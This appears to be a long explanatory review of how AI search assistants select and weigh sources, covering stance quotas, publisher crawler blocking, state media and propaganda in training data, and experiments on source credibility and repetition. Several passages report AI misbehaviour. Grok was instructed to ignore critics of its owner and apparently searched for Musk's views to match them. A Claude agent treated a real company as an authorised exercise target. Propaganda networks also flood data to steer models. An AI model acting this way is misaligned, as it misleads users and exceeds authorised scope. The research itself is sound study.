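Yang and colleagues tested a rule that selects by stance instead. A small classifier labels the retriever's top 20 passages as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system takes the top two supporting passages, the top two opposing ones and one neutral one. If a category has too few passages, the system searches down to rank 50. The full version also gives the model a warning that the documents may be unbalanced and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. The table gives the scores with seven added documents per topic.

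| How the system chose the five passages | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by similarity | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five, plus the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| MMR | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Stance quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Stance quota, plus the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

MMR removed about half of the shift. It let through slightly fewer of the added documents than the quota did, but when those documents were opposing, the answers leaned further towards the opposing side with MMR. The documents already in the collection also have stances, which MMR doesn't balance. When the added documents were supporting, the difference between MMR and the quota was too small to be clear.

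Across all four shares and both directions, the quota and the instruction together moved the score 0.106 to 0.350 closer to zero. The evidence was weakest at the smallest share, 6.4%, where chance could explain the improvement in both directions. At the two largest shares, the quota alone moved the score 0.186 to 0.287 closer to zero, while the instruction alone, which cannot supply arguments missing from the context, moved it 0.019 to 0.130.

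The quota depends on the classifier, which mislabelled at least one of the five selected passages in 23% to 30% of questions. On a question about electronic voting machines, two passages supported the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier labelled both as opposing because of those attacks, so they filled the opposing places. The model received four supporting passages and no opposing ones, and all four came from the added documents. In about 2% of cases, the search found no neutral passage, and the next-ranked passage filled the neutral place whatever its stance.

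The rule has few other drawbacks. On a graphics processor, the classifier labelled 20 passages in about 1.5% of the time it took to generate an answer. A model also rated answers drawn from the original collection, with no documents added. Answers produced with the quota and the instruction scored 4.5 out of 5 for covering the relevant arguments, compared with 4.0 for those produced without them. Accuracy scores were nearly the same.

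### False balance on settled questions

A system that always shows two documents on each side will do so even when one side is wrong. Yang and colleagues didn't test questions with settled answers, so their results don't show how much harm the quota would do on such questions.

If each supporting study doubles the odds that the sweetener is safe and each opposing study halves them, eight supporting and two opposing studies turn even odds into 64 to 1. The quota gives the model only two of each, so a model that treats them as a fair sample stays at 1 to 1. Telling the model about the quota would not restore the lost evidence, because the system returns the same mixture whichever side is right, as long as the collection contains at least two documents for each side. Searching down to rank 50 makes this worse because it can promote a fringe document from far down the list to fill an empty place.

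Amirshahi and colleagues varied the mix of correct and false documents on health questions with known answers, though they did not test a stance quota. The table gives results for GPT-4.1 on 27 general health questions, worded to agree with the correct answer. A language model wrote the false documents from scratch to argue for the wrong answer, and documents of this kind were the most damaging in the study.

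| What the model had to read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 92.5% |
| One false document | 1.7% |
| One correct and one false document | 39% to 45%, depending on their order |
| Eight correct passages and two false ones | 100% |
| Eight false passages and two correct ones | 4% |

The model was far less accurate with an even split of documents than with none, while a mixture that roughly matched the state of the evidence did no harm. This supports the objection to fixed quotas, with some reservations. The false documents were written to deceive, and an honest study with a minority finding might do less harm. The eight-to-two mixtures also contained ten passages instead of two and put the majority side first, so the proportions may not fully explain the difference in accuracy. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and newer ones may rely more on what they learned in training.

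The same figures show that a quota could help on a settled question when false documents have taken over the search results, as they did in the reranking test. Requiring as many correct documents as false ones would probably raise accuracy, though not to the level the model reached without searching.

A quota in proportion to the evidence would avoid the false balance, but the system would have to get the proportions from somewhere other than its search results, which may themselves be skewed. A systematic review or a register of studies could supply them for some medical questions. Another option is to apply the even quota only to contested questions. The added instruction similarly calls for balance only "if the question is genuinely contested", but the quota has already removed most of the evidence by the time the model reads that instruction. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by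 taking their topics from a public list of controversial issues. An assistant in use would have to decide whether each new question was settled before choosing which documents to read.

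## Who decides which sources the system can use

A search can rank only the documents in its collection. Suppose the journals that published the eight reassuring sweetener studies block the assistant's crawler, the program that gathers web pages for it. Those studies may then never reach the collection, and neither a better retriever nor a stance quota can add them to the results. Training is likewise limited to the text that was collected. Developers, publishers, app operators and governments help decide which sources are available before the shopper types her question, and interested parties publish material that AI systems may pick up.

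### Product decisions at AI companies

Klonick and DiResta (2026) argue in *Invisible Source Skew* that developers' routine decisions can change what the public reads without anyone intending it. Their main example is Reddit, a discussion site that has licensed its data to OpenAI and Google in deals reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million each. The analytics firm Promptwatch estimated that Reddit supplied 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers between 18 July and 7 August 2026. The share began to fall on 8 August and averaged 0.52% from 14 to 17 August, a drop of 86%.

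Nobody outside OpenAI knows the cause. ChatGPT changed how it turns questions into search queries on the day the decline began, so the decline may be a side effect, but the timing doesn't prove it. An earlier fall, in September 2025, took Reddit from roughly 10% of citations to about 2%. Google had just stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once, and some analysts blamed that change. Semrush, another analytics firm, doubted that it could explain the whole drop and suggested that OpenAI might also have cut back on sources it had cited heavily. These figures and explanations are estimates and guesses by outsiders, who cannot check them against OpenAI's records.

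A source can be cited less often without the answers becoming skewed. Fewer forum anecdotes might improve an answer about the sweetener, but they would make an answer about how other patients coped with chemotherapy less useful. To find out whether the answers got better or worse, someone would have to compare ChatGPT's replies to the same questions before and after the change.

A source can also stay in use after its owner stops maintaining it. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, with articles written and edited by the company's Grok model. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decision on any suggestion in more than three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the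 article text. In June, the SpaceX entry still didn't mention the company's stock market listing, although several users had submitted the correction.

Other AI systems cite Grokipedia. In March, the analytics firm Ahrefs reported roughly 356,000 such citations, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. Grokipedia's updates stopped after that, so the count doesn't include citations of the frozen version. Klonick and DiResta worry that someone who reads a ChatGPT answer may not know that it relies on Grokipedia, let alone that nobody has corrected the entry since April.

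Their third example concerns training text. In August 2026 Google bid $10 million and won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records, which include about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. Google has promised to remove personally identifying information. The sale was not final when Klonick and DiResta wrote, and they don't claim to know how Google would use the data. But healthy companies are unlikely to sell their emails to AI developers, so a model that learned how businesses work from such records would learn mostly from businesses that failed.

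### Publishers that block crawlers and publishers that sell licences

A website can list the crawlers it does not want in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the files of reputable news sites with those of misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. A crawler that obeys these files therefore loses far more reputable news than misinformation. Reliability may not be the whole reason for the gap, since reputable sites also tend to be more popular and may have more staff to manage access.

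There is evidence that publishers opting out has already changed at least one large training collection. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models, for pages from state media, a term they use for everything from editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to outlets that a government controls. In the English crawls, government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013, about 60% from late 2016 to mid-2024, and 93% by 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last jump to opt-outs because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed much less.

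The 93% figure uses labels from 2025, when the monitoring project behind them reclassified the US government's international broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises substantially, from 33% to 82%. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013.

Blocking has a less predictable effect on search, partly because many companies use separate crawlers for training and for answering questions. According to the consultancy FT Strategies, 23 of 70 publishers blocked OpenAI's training crawler but gave its search crawler some access. Other publishers block both. In *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, a study by the marketing firm BuzzStream, 79% of top news sites blocked training crawlers and 71% blocked crawlers that fetch pages for answers. Press Gazette reported that the few large publishers that blocked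 none of the study's 11 crawlers included Fox News, The Independent, GB News and Politico.

Publishers that block AI crawlers often still appear in AI answers. A later study, BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often*, found that 70.6% of the top news sites blocking ChatGPT's page-fetching crawler still appeared among the AI citations it collected. This is weak evidence about ChatGPT itself, because the data also covered three Google products, as PPC Land reported, and a site counted as present no matter how rarely a system cited it. *The New Readers* (ElBermawy, 2026), a marketing firm's analysis of 31 million citations, concludes that blocking works only against companies that honour it. It found no working opt-out for Grok, DeepSeek or Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results), which together produced about half of the news citations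 in its sample.

*ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found no BBC content in ChatGPT's answers to news questions. The BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its content, but Google's AI Overviews still used it in 52.5% of answers and the search assistant Perplexity in 36%. The Guardian, which has licensing agreements with AI companies, was the most common source in Google's Gemini, appearing in 53% of answers. Two people who ask different assistants about the same event may therefore read summaries of different news outlets, and the reason has more to do with contracts than with the quality of the reporting.

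Citations are also concentrated. Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026) reports IPPR's finding that, on average, one news brand received 34% of each tool's journalistic citations and the leading brand was four times as prominent as the next. Semafor's *Chatbots are learning from Reddit and LinkedIn* (2026) describes a March study by Semrush in which the top models mostly cited those two sites, rather than news outlets, for questions in general. Reddit's fall in ChatGPT came five months later. Concentration makes such changes matter more, because an assistant that takes a third of its news from one outlet will also take on much of that outlet's choice of stories, and will lose that third if a contract ends.

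### Instructions to ignore a source

An app's operator can exclude sources without removing them from the collection, by telling the model to ignore them. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and said an employee had added it without approval. In July 2025, Grok searched for Musk's own views before answering some contested questions. xAI said it had not instructed Grok to do this, and that the model had inferred that it should match its maker's opinions. In another case, xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's software had steered it towards a particular political topic (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *State media control influences large language models*).

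Users discovered both the February instruction and the July searches because Grok sometimes displayed its instructions or its search steps. An assistant that hid them could behave the same way for much longer before anyone noticed.

### State media and censored text

Governments influence models that they neither own nor regulate, because a government that controls the press also controls much of what people in that country can publish online. Waight and colleagues took news articles that Chinese authorities had scripted or distributed and searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public training collection. About 3.1 million documents matched. That is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the matching share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12%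 of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of this text.

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers gave models the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated articles and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included them.

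To test whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues further trained the open model Llama 2 on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese questions were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had smaller effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The experiment probably overstates the effect in commercial models, because text added at the end of training tends to have more influence, and Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese.

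The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese, as expected if models draw mainly on text in the language of the question. Waight and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, with the answers translated so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that weren't about China. Across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language, answers in the local language favoured the government more, relative to answers in English, in countries with less press freedom.

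Those models are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. Messing, a co-author of the paper, repeated the tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, strongly favoured China in English as well as Chinese, so the language of the question does not fully explain the answers.

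If a model favours China more in Chinese than in English, that alone does not prove that state media caused the difference, because Chinese speakers might write more favourably about China even without censorship. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all 11 models leaned further towards China in Mandarin, and describes this as an association, not a proven cause. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) attributes geopolitical bias mainly to post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust how a model answers. When questioned in Chinese instead of English, five of its seven post-trained models moved towards China and two moved away, a split that chance could easily produce.

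The same study tested the seven models before post-training. All of them leaned more towards China in Chinese, though most only slightly, as expected if the language difference came from the training text. Post-training did not reliably widen that difference. Both explanations may therefore be partly right. Training text may create the gap between languages, and post-training may shift a model's answers in every language.

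Users may not notice the slant, because the models seldom refuse to answer, and without a refusal users have less reason to suspect that something is missing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found framing that matched the Chinese state's position in 15.98% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of answers to English ones. The models refused 3.38% of Chinese prompts and 4.87% of English ones.

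Languages with little text online are more exposed to state media. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual collection, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. The figure for Chinese was only 0.2%, because there is so much other Chinese text. That figure counts only the outlets' own websites, not the copies that Waight and colleagues found elsewhere. Not all of this material is propaganda, since the 6.8% of Māori pages that came from state media were all from independent broadcasters.

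State media can also enter through search. Li and colleagues asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the claimants' languages. When the system searched only the state media of the country whose language the question used, the answers differed more between languages than when it searched all the claimants' state media together. The difference was largest when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. Pooling the claimants' media made answers more consistent but moved them further from the reference answers, which came from Wikipedia, so the test could not show errors in Wikipedia itself.

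### The Pravda network and data voids

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, a research group quoted on the AI Incident Database. Few people read these articles. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. It warned of "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with false claims to get them into a model's training text or search results.

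Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test a month later and found little support for this. They blame data voids, which are topics with few reliable documents, so a search returns whatever exists.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Based on 15 false stories that the network had spread | 13: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, and five on narrow claims from Pravda stories |
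| Chatbots | Ten | Four: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |
| Answers citing a Pravda site | No comparable figure | 8% (34 of 416) |

Differences between the questions explain part of the gap. Many news organisations have answered the question "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?", but hardly anyone except Pravda has written about whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 20 were replies to narrow questions like the one about Armenia and 14 were replies to questions from NewsGuard. None were replies to the three questions on well-known claims.

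But the mix of questions can't explain the whole gap. The five NewsGuard questions produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 answers that repeated a false claim had come from those five, their rate would be 13%, well below NewsGuard's 33%. The rest must come from other differences, such as the ten other stories, the six other chatbots, the wording, or the way each team counted. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions. They say NewsGuard used prompts designed to evade safety filters and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much each difference matters.

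The data void and grooming explanations are compatible. Someone might have published a Pravda page to groom chatbots, and a search might return it because of a data void. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes everything. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by one of the NewsGuard report's authors, describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. The test by Alyukov and colleagues does count against the stronger claim that Pravda had changed chatbots' answers on subjects that reputable outlets cover well.

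Only four of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda page used the link to support a false claim. But about a third of the others presented Pravda's account as one of several conflicting reports, which made an invented story seem merely disputed.

Data voids also occur outside propaganda. If a manufacturer launched a new sweetener, its press release might be the only document about the product for months. An assistant that searched for safety information would find the press release every time, even if no one had manipulated the ranking. Alyukov and colleagues propose remedies that include warnings on searches that reach a void and support for reliable outlets that could fill it.

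### The case for curation

Developers still have reason to select sources. A developer who took everything a crawler could reach would also have a skewed sample, because it would contain many misinformation sites that allow crawlers and far fewer of the news sites that block them. The sample would also reflect censorship, since a developer who leaves censored text unfiltered accepts the government's selection. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed known disinformation sites and filtered Russian-language text on certain topics. They point out that Russian law restricts what people may publish about LGBT rights, so most Russian web text on that subject gives the state's view, regardless of what Russians think.

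Filtering out material that a censor promoted does not restore what the censor suppressed, so the model may end up knowing little about the subject. People also disagree about which sources to exclude. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger wants the site to abolish what he calls "source blacklists", and critics like him see political bias in its preference for CNN over The Federalist. Grokipedia is more permissive. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta reports that Cornell Tech researchers found it had cited the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times and the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times.

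Readers can at least argue about this, because both encyclopedias list their sources and Wikipedia also publishes its edits and the disputes over them. Klonick and DiResta make a similar point about newspapers and libraries, which were never neutral, but readers could see their choices and attribute them to someone. Researchers could measure how much state media is in FineWeb and CulturaX because those collections are public. For commercial models, they had to infer its presence from how the models completed half-finished phrases. For ChatGPT's use of Reddit, they have only estimates from marketing firms.

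Developers have some reason for secrecy, since people could exploit a published ranking rule. That reason is weaker for lists of excluded sites and licensing deals, or for dated notices that a search system has changed. Where full publication would be risky, a developer could give independent auditors access instead. An auditor with such access could have run the same few thousand questions through ChatGPT's search on 7 August and again on 14 August, then reported which sources had replaced Reddit and whether the answers had changed.

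## How a model weighs sources that disagree

Suppose the search returns five documents about the sweetener, three calling it safe and two calling it risky. The model has to turn them into one answer. Unless a developer has added a separate step for judging sources, each document's weight depends on whatever features of the text happen to affect the model's output.

### Retrieved text against training

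When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model often follows the document. In tests by Amirshahi and colleagues, a single false document eliminated nearly all of GPT-4.1's correct answers. Developers want models to follow documents to some extent, because training text from last year can't include a regulator's decision from last month.

When the documents contradict each other, the model can't follow all of them, and its training again affects its answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models' answers followed the document that matched their training. The models also favoured documents that were more relevant to the question, claims that appeared more often, and text written by a language model. If the training text mostly repeated an early health scare, the assistant's answer may therefore follow the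 two documents that report a risk.

In an early study from 2024, Wan, Wallace and Klein found that models favoured documents relevant to the question and largely ignored signs of credibility. Schuster and colleagues point out that the study examined the content of the evidence but not its source.

### Institutions, individuals and repetition

To test the effect of the source alone, Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and events. A pair might give two birth dates for the same person, one from an invented civil registry and one from an invented social media user. Neither the person nor the sources existed, so training could not favour either date. The researchers measured

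source preference = P(A | facts with sources named) − P(A | facts alone)

where A is the answer that the first source gives. They presented every pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or last item.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either named individuals or social media users. All 13 gave more weight to facts with a source than to facts without one. They also gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. The researchers don't claim that this ranking is correct. A government registry is a good source for a birth date, but a government may be a poor source on how it treats its critics.

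Repetition easily overturned the ranking. The researchers set one government source against social media users in three ways.

| What the model saw on the social media side | Average change in preference | Which side the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 points | Government |
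| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

Printing the same user's table twice had about five times the effect of naming a second user, even though the repeated table adds no evidence. The models responded far more to repeated text than to the number of sources. This is a very simple form of correlation neglect, and it suggests that three copies of a sweetener manufacturer's press release could outweigh one report from a food regulator.

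An instruction to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answers with a repeated table as the original model gave without one. The training minimised

loss = 0.2 × D(original without repetition ‖ copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition ‖ copy with repetition)

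where D measures how far the copy's answer probabilities depart from the original's. The first term preserves the existing source preferences and the second removes the effect of repetition. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this cut the repetition effect by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when a government source faced information with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

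The method has been tested only this once, on a small model answering multiple-choice questions with no room for reasoning. Deleting duplicate tables would also have solved the problem. Real articles that share a source usually differ in wording, so software can't remove them as easily, and it is unclear whether the training would work on them.

### Recognising the better source and relying on it

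A model can identify the more reliable source and still ignore that information when it answers. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In the central test, two observers gave conflicting reports, and one observer had been correct more often in the past. The researchers asked the models which observer had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which report to back. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

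If a model always backed the observer with the better record, the swap would change its choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. If it ignored the records, the effect would be zero. The table gives this effect for six of the models, along with the effects of three other features.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of independent evidence | Effect of when the events happened | Effect of order in the text |
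|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

All six models could identify the observer with the better record, but the swap had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choices and completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's. The scenarios have no correct answer at this stage, so a bigger effect isn't always better. Still, past accuracy is relevant evidence, so giving it no weight is hard to justify.

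Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether reports rested on independent evidence and hardly at all to sources' past accuracy, while GPT-6 Sol did nearly the reverse. A manufacturer that circulated many versions of one study might therefore influence GPT-6 Sol more than GPT-5.4.

How models weigh sources can change. When Zhang and colleagues added a principle for weighting evidence to an organised record of the same facts, the effect of past accuracy rose by 39.2 and 47.2 points in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. A smaller Qwen model instead became more sensitive to where the evidence came from. All three still answered correctly whenever a trusted record settled the question.

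### Recency against reliability

Newer evidence often deserves more weight, but not if the newer source is worse. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) asked seven small open-weight models to predict whether a risk, such as a patient's risk of deterioration, would be high or low a minute later. The models saw a series of readings and a written summary that pointed to opposite answers.

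The models did better when the correct source was the more recent one than when it was the more reliable one. This may be partly because of how the researchers signalled reliability. They marked a source as unreliable by deleting half the readings from a series or by adding a note that a summary rested on partly corrupted data. Neither signal shows that the information the model receives is wrong, whereas a reading from five minutes ago is clearly a better guide to the next minute than one from half an hour ago.

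Forecasts from an outside tool caused the most errors. The prompt said the tool had analysed the same observations the model could see, so its forecast added no new data. Some models still followed a wrong forecast almost every time if it came after the observations. Llama and Mistral models were better at resisting wrong forecasts. Text generally had more influence when it came last in the prompt, so an assistant built on one of these models might change its advice on the sweetener if the same documents arrived in a different order. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, text order had little effect on most of the leading models but a moderate effect on GPT-5.4.

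### How much to discount a reporter

Documents often pass on evidence second-hand, and a reader then has to discount it for the chance that the reporter is wrong. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, built a test in which the right discount follows from Bayes' rule. One urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue. A reporter draws a chip from one of them and announces its colour, and the model has to judge which urn it came from. If a share p of the chips in the red urn are red, the blue urn has the same share of blue chips, and the reporter is truthful with probability q, then a report of "red" multiplies the odds of the red urn by

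[(1 − p) + q(2p − 1)] ÷ [p − q(2p − 1)]

With p at 2/3, a fully reliable report doubles the odds, as one of the sweetener studies does. A report with the experiment's actual reliability of 0.8 multiplies them by 1.5, and one with a reliability of 0.5 leaves them unchanged. The models had to estimate the reliability, q, from a short description of the reporter, which the researchers varied at random.

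Many models either discounted the report moderately or ignored it. They often set q, the reporter's estimated reliability, to exactly 0.5 and hardly ever chose a value between 0.5 and 0.6. GPT-5.6 Terra was more extreme, treating the reporter as worthless in about a third of sessions and as perfectly reliable in almost all the others. Claude Opus 5 never ignored a report and was somewhat too trusting, with average estimates between 0.86 and 0.92.

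The race given in a reporter's description affected whether models discarded their reports, even though it had no bearing on honesty. With more time to reason, GPT-5.6 Luna discarded reports from people described as Black in 46% of sessions and from people described as white in 9%. When it did estimate reliability, it rated Black reporters slightly higher, at 0.85 against 0.81 for white reporters. An audit of those estimates alone would have missed the information lost when reports were discarded. The gap varied widely between models, and Terra discarded reports from white people somewhat more often than reports from Black people.

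When Luna had less time to reason, a warning that the reports "are not always accurate" widened the racial gap in which reports it discarded. It discarded 72% of reports from Black reporters instead of 34%, and 37% of those from white reporters instead of 13%. Its estimates fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.77. Showing the model whether each report had been true helped. Over twelve rounds with this feedback, Luna's average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76, and the racial gap fell below 0.02 in four of the five model settings tested. An assistant reading search results rarely gets such feedback.

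### A lying source or a changed world

Suppose a website has called a sweetener safe for years and now calls it dangerous. The evidence may have changed, or a competitor may have bought the site. The site's own articles aren't enough to tell which happened, but independently checking one of them might be.

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) turns this problem into a game with two options, one of which earns a point each round. A source reports the results. After round four, the winning option may switch, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may happen. The prompt also gives the true result of one later round. If that result matches the source's report, the source is honest, because a source that starts lying in this game never stops.

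Three large open-weight models identified a lying source in 93% to 100% of cases, but they often accused an honest one.

| Model | Called an honest source a liar when nothing had changed | Called an honest source a liar when the winning option had switched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 58% |

Nik Khah had set rules in advance for discarding unreliable results, and on a strict reading they exclude both Llama figures and the 58%. The remaining figures still show the problem in two Qwen models, neither of them recent. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and might do better if they could compare the record and the report step by step.

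Irrelevant details affected whether the models recognized an honest source as honest. The Qwen models did worse when the record concerned round six instead of round five, and Llama's accuracy depended on which letter stood for "honest". A correct verdict often had no effect on what the models did next. When Nik Khah asked in a separate prompt which of two new options would pay, the Qwen models followed the source's report more than 80% of the time in games where they had correctly called it a liar.

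### False conclusions from true fragments

Accurate sources that don't contradict each other can also mislead a model if it infers a connection that none of them reports. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this with 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. They gave 14 models feeds of posts that were consistent with the record but arranged to suggest a rumour. Each model described what had happened before seeing the rumour, then judged whether the feed supported the rumour.

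Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one feed about the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the posts placed a police officer at the scene near the start and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In another feed, the model treated a count of 13 people at a café siege as the number of hostages.

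In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of all runs ended with the model accepting the rumour after reporting a confidence of 0.8 or more in its own first account. Asking two of the smaller models to reason step by step made them accept more rumours. Hu and colleagues also describe a recent case at Anthropic, in which a Claude agent decided that a real company was part of an authorised security exercise because its name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were reachable from the exercise network.

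Some of these errors may have come from training, because the events are famous and a model that already believed a rumour might have credited it to the feed. Control tests give better evidence that the posts mattered. Removing the post that most increased belief in a rumour reversed the verdict in 15.5% of feeds on average, compared with 4.8% for a randomly chosen post. But the researchers found similar patterns of influence in invented worlds where the posts did prove the claim, so a post's influence doesn't show whether it is misleading. None of the 14 models was released in 2026, so newer ones may accept fewer rumours.

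Combining several answers helped little. Hu and colleagues ran each model five times per rumour and took a majority vote, but the vote still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When another model reviewed the feed and all five reports, it accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. Voting reduces random errors only if each run is right more often than wrong. If each run had an independent 70% chance of accepting a rumour, a majority vote of five would accept it 84% of the time. The five runs also read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence.

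### Checking for direct support

Hu and colleagues then tried checking whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. Posts about delayed flights and crowded terminals make it plausible that an airport has closed, but only something like an official closure notice establishes it. A language model labels each post, and the system issues a warning if the feed strongly promotes a claim that no post directly supports. The system flagged 91.1% of the misleading feeds and 4.4% of feeds that simply listed posts from the same events in chronological order.

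With this check, four models judged 158 rumours and 80 true claims more accurately, by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on feeds with real names and 5.6 to 13.7 points on new feeds with fictional names. However, the models could now also answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for every rumour. The experiment does not separate the effect of that option from the effect of the warning.

For comparison, a system that accepted no claims would have scored 66.4%, being right about all 158 rumours and wrong about all 80 true claims. With the check, the models scored 68.3% to 76.8% on the feeds with fictional names, and each scored lower on those with real names. Much of the gain may therefore come from accepting fewer claims, whether true or false.

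Many true claims also failed the check, which found a directly supporting post for only 38.8% of them, compared with 6.3% of the rumours. The check also can't recognise support that depends on several documents. For example, one study might show that the body converts the sweetener into a certain compound, and another that this compound is harmless at the relevant dose. The two studies have to be read together to support the claim that the sweetener is safe. Hu and colleagues suggest sending flagged claims to a person, who could look for such combined support.

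### Selection neglect or a partial discount

Most of these tests vary how reliable a source is, but a source can be reliable about everything it reports and still leave out half the evidence. In these tests, models do give some sources less weight, but often too late or for the wrong reasons. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, a 2026 paper on how models update a stated rate, Qwen3-8B did not initially discount a figure from an unreliable source. After 16 contrary observations, it retained 30% of that figure, compared with 77% of one from a reliable source. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that models followed Bayes' rule fairly well with true evidence but not with other kinds.

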